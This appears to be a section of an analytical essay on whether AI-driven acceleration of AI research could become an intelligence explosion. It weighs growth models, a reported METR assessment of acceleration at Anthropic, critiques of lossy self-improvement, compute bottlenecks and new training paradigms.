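In the growth model, A becomes infinite within a finite time whenever the exponent is above 1. This can't happen if each trip round the loop takes at least, say, a month. There are only finitely many months before any given date, and each trip adds only a finite amount, however large. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite. For that, two conditions must hold:

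- The generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.
- The gains, added together, have no upper limit.

In 1985, Ray Solomonoff described how an endless series of doublings in computer speed could fit into a finite time. If AI researchers doubled the speed of computers in two years, and then worked twice as fast, the next doubling would take one year and the one after that six months. All the doublings together would take four years. If the doublings instead took 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total time would grow without limit.

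Generation times in AI range from seconds, for an agent editing its own harness, to decades, for a new generation of chip-making machines. The fast loops change only a small part of the system, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* predicts that they will run out of gains unless the slower ones also produce them. Improving pretraining takes months. If the whole loop takes at least three months and each pass makes AI 50% better, growth settles at about fivefold a year. This exponential growth continues until the available improvements run out.

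In Burtsev's model, an extra gain can grow at most R-fold per development cycle, even with more money or faster research.

The generation time slows an intelligence explosion but doesn't cause a plateau. If AI made research ten times as fast and did nothing else, a year would bring a decade's worth of progress. Slow loops also make forecasts harder. If monthly growth rises from 10% to 20% to 30% and the pattern continues, growth is faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time, though the early months may suggest that it will. Like Lenski's bacteria and the Avida populations, an AI laboratory produces only a finite stretch of data, and many different curves fit it.

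### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small METR team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on models, staffing and computing power. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

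The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found scores rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which exaggerates the speed-up, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

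METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

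Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more productive researchers must have become if the pace of AI progress has doubled. Since growth in training computation has not sped up, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and chips matter equally, progress depends on the square root of labour productivity, so that productivity must have risen four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, which raises the estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

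On this account, AI research is already using up its easy improvements faster, but AI's help has so far more than made up for the loss. That help has to keep growing for the new pace to last. Self-reports are weak support for the tenfold figure, though. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company itself says in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

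Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI. METR ruled out training compute as an explanation, but Anthropic also had good reason to buy more compute for experiments once AI made its researchers faster. Counting this growth in experimental compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. The acceleration is just as large on this view, but continuing it would take more chips as well as better AI.

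### Research without a clear score

Most of the evidence for acceleration comes from tasks with checkable answers. Building a better model also involves work without checkable answers, and two of the main arguments against an intelligence explosion rely on this.

Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI will become central to building AI, but argues that an explosion would also require that models keep improving themselves, that each round bring larger gains than the last, and that no efficiency be lost. Lambert expects friction to prevent all three, and progress to be closer to linear than exponential. Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test set, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. In the later stages of training, most of the difficulty lies in the last few per cent of performance, and an agent can easily gain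 that at the expense of other abilities. Adding more agents also brings more repetition.

The model by Cunningham and colleagues can describe this situation. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal resources, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the resources that process needs to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. They call the result a growth spurt, because progress speeds up and then slows to the pace of the part that AI doesn't improve. AI is most likely to help where results are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, and less likely to help design new architectures.

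Lambert wrote in March 2026, before METR's assessment, and forecast at least a year of rapid progress, so a temporary doubling in pace does not refute the prediction of nearly linear progress. That prediction will have failed if the pace keeps increasing for several more years.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, thinks AI research is fairly similar to the work AI already does best. Smith quotes his comparison with mathematics, where models succeed through persistence and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. Within a few years, they went from unreliable addition to solving famous problems. Patel says results in AI research can also be checked, and he expects AI to match the best human researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months.

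The comparison works well for tasks such as speeding up a program. It is weaker for deciding whether a new training method will work in a very large model, because a proof checker gives an exact answer quickly, while a large training run is slow and expensive, and a result from a small experiment may not hold at full size.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study from the summer of 2026 that tested agents on research they could not score automatically. The agents received research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. They had to design experiments, run them and interpret the results without seeing the papers, and the human researchers then graded their work. The agents could build the software they needed, but did badly at nearly everything else. They made poor use of feedback and kept following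 approaches that had clearly failed, without recognising that, in the study's words, "the right move is to start over".

To get past a local optimum, a search needs to recognize when to abandon its current approach. The agents in the study could improve an approach, but they didn't notice when to abandon it. Salvaggio adds that METR relied heavily on benchmarks with automatically checkable answers, so its assessment could show a large speed-up even if this weakness remained.

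However, the study tested agents working alone. At a laboratory, people can choose the questions and stop failing projects while AI does the rest, which may be enough to double the pace of research. The weakness matters more for a loop that has to run without people.

### Too few ideas or too few experiments?

Limited computing power also slows AI research, and people can easily confuse it with niche exhaustion. When improvements in a niche are running out, each one takes more experiments than the last. A shortage of chips limits how many experiments a laboratory can run in a month. Both slow progress, but buying more chips fixes only the shortage.

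Growing budgets can therefore hide the fact that improvements are getting harder to find. If each improvement takes twice as many experiments as the last, but researchers can also run twice as many experiments in the same time, progress looks steady. It would slow as soon as the supply of chips stopped growing. A laboratory could check for this by recording how many experiments each improvement took, but outsiders don't have these figures.

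Experiments use most of the computing power in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only about 10% of its research computing power on final training runs in 2024, and the rest on experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If AI makes labour ten times as productive and the supply of chips stays the same, progress is only about 3.5 times as fast.

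A fixed supply of chips can stop progress from accelerating. Suppose β is 0.75 and AI labour grows in proportion to A. If each experiment needs as much compute as before, only labour grows, and each doubling of A takes 1.15 times as long as the last. If better algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments, in proportion to A, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last. Eth and Davidson suggest this as a way around the bottleneck, since algorithmic improvements have made experiments more efficient in the past.

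Whether it will work depends on how large the experiments have to be. If researchers must test ideas on models nearly as large as the latest ones, and those keep growing, experiments may never get cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues say the answer is unclear. An attempt to measure how well labour can replace experimental computing power was also inconclusive.

Over longer periods, a shortage of chips becomes harder to separate from a shortage of ideas. In the 2025 estimates of pretraining efficiency, algorithms improved faster for the largest models than for small ones, which suggests that some improvements help only at large scale. If so, more computing power makes new improvements possible and also allows more tests of old ones. If limits on electricity or money stopped computing power from growing, the range of possible improvements would stop expanding too, and the shortage of chips would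 lead to a shortage of ideas worth testing.

### Do new paradigms reset the returns?

Researchers can get past niche exhaustion if they can move to a new niche. In AI, this would be a new paradigm, meaning a different general way of building or training models. In Burtsev's model, each paradigm has a limit on what it can achieve, and progress gets harder as a system approaches it. If R starts at 2 and falls in proportion to the room left, it reaches 1 halfway to the limit, and further gains no longer reinforce one another. If a new paradigm then doubles the limit, R rises to 3 and another period of acceleration can begin.

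Reinforcement learning for reasoning seems to have worked somewhat like this. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, the length of task that models can complete grew about threefold a year before 2024 and has grown about tenfold a year since. Part of the speedup may be temporary, because developers initially used little computing power for reinforcement learning and could increase it very quickly. The post predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of total computing power. METR found no such slowdown at Anthropic in October 2026, though it used a different measure.

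AI research has therefore entered at least one new niche when it needed one. People led that move, with far weaker AI assistants than they have now, so it isn't evidence that AI can find the next niche unaided. A laboratory would need AI with that ability only if it were fully automated and its current paradigm couldn't take it far beyond human researchers.
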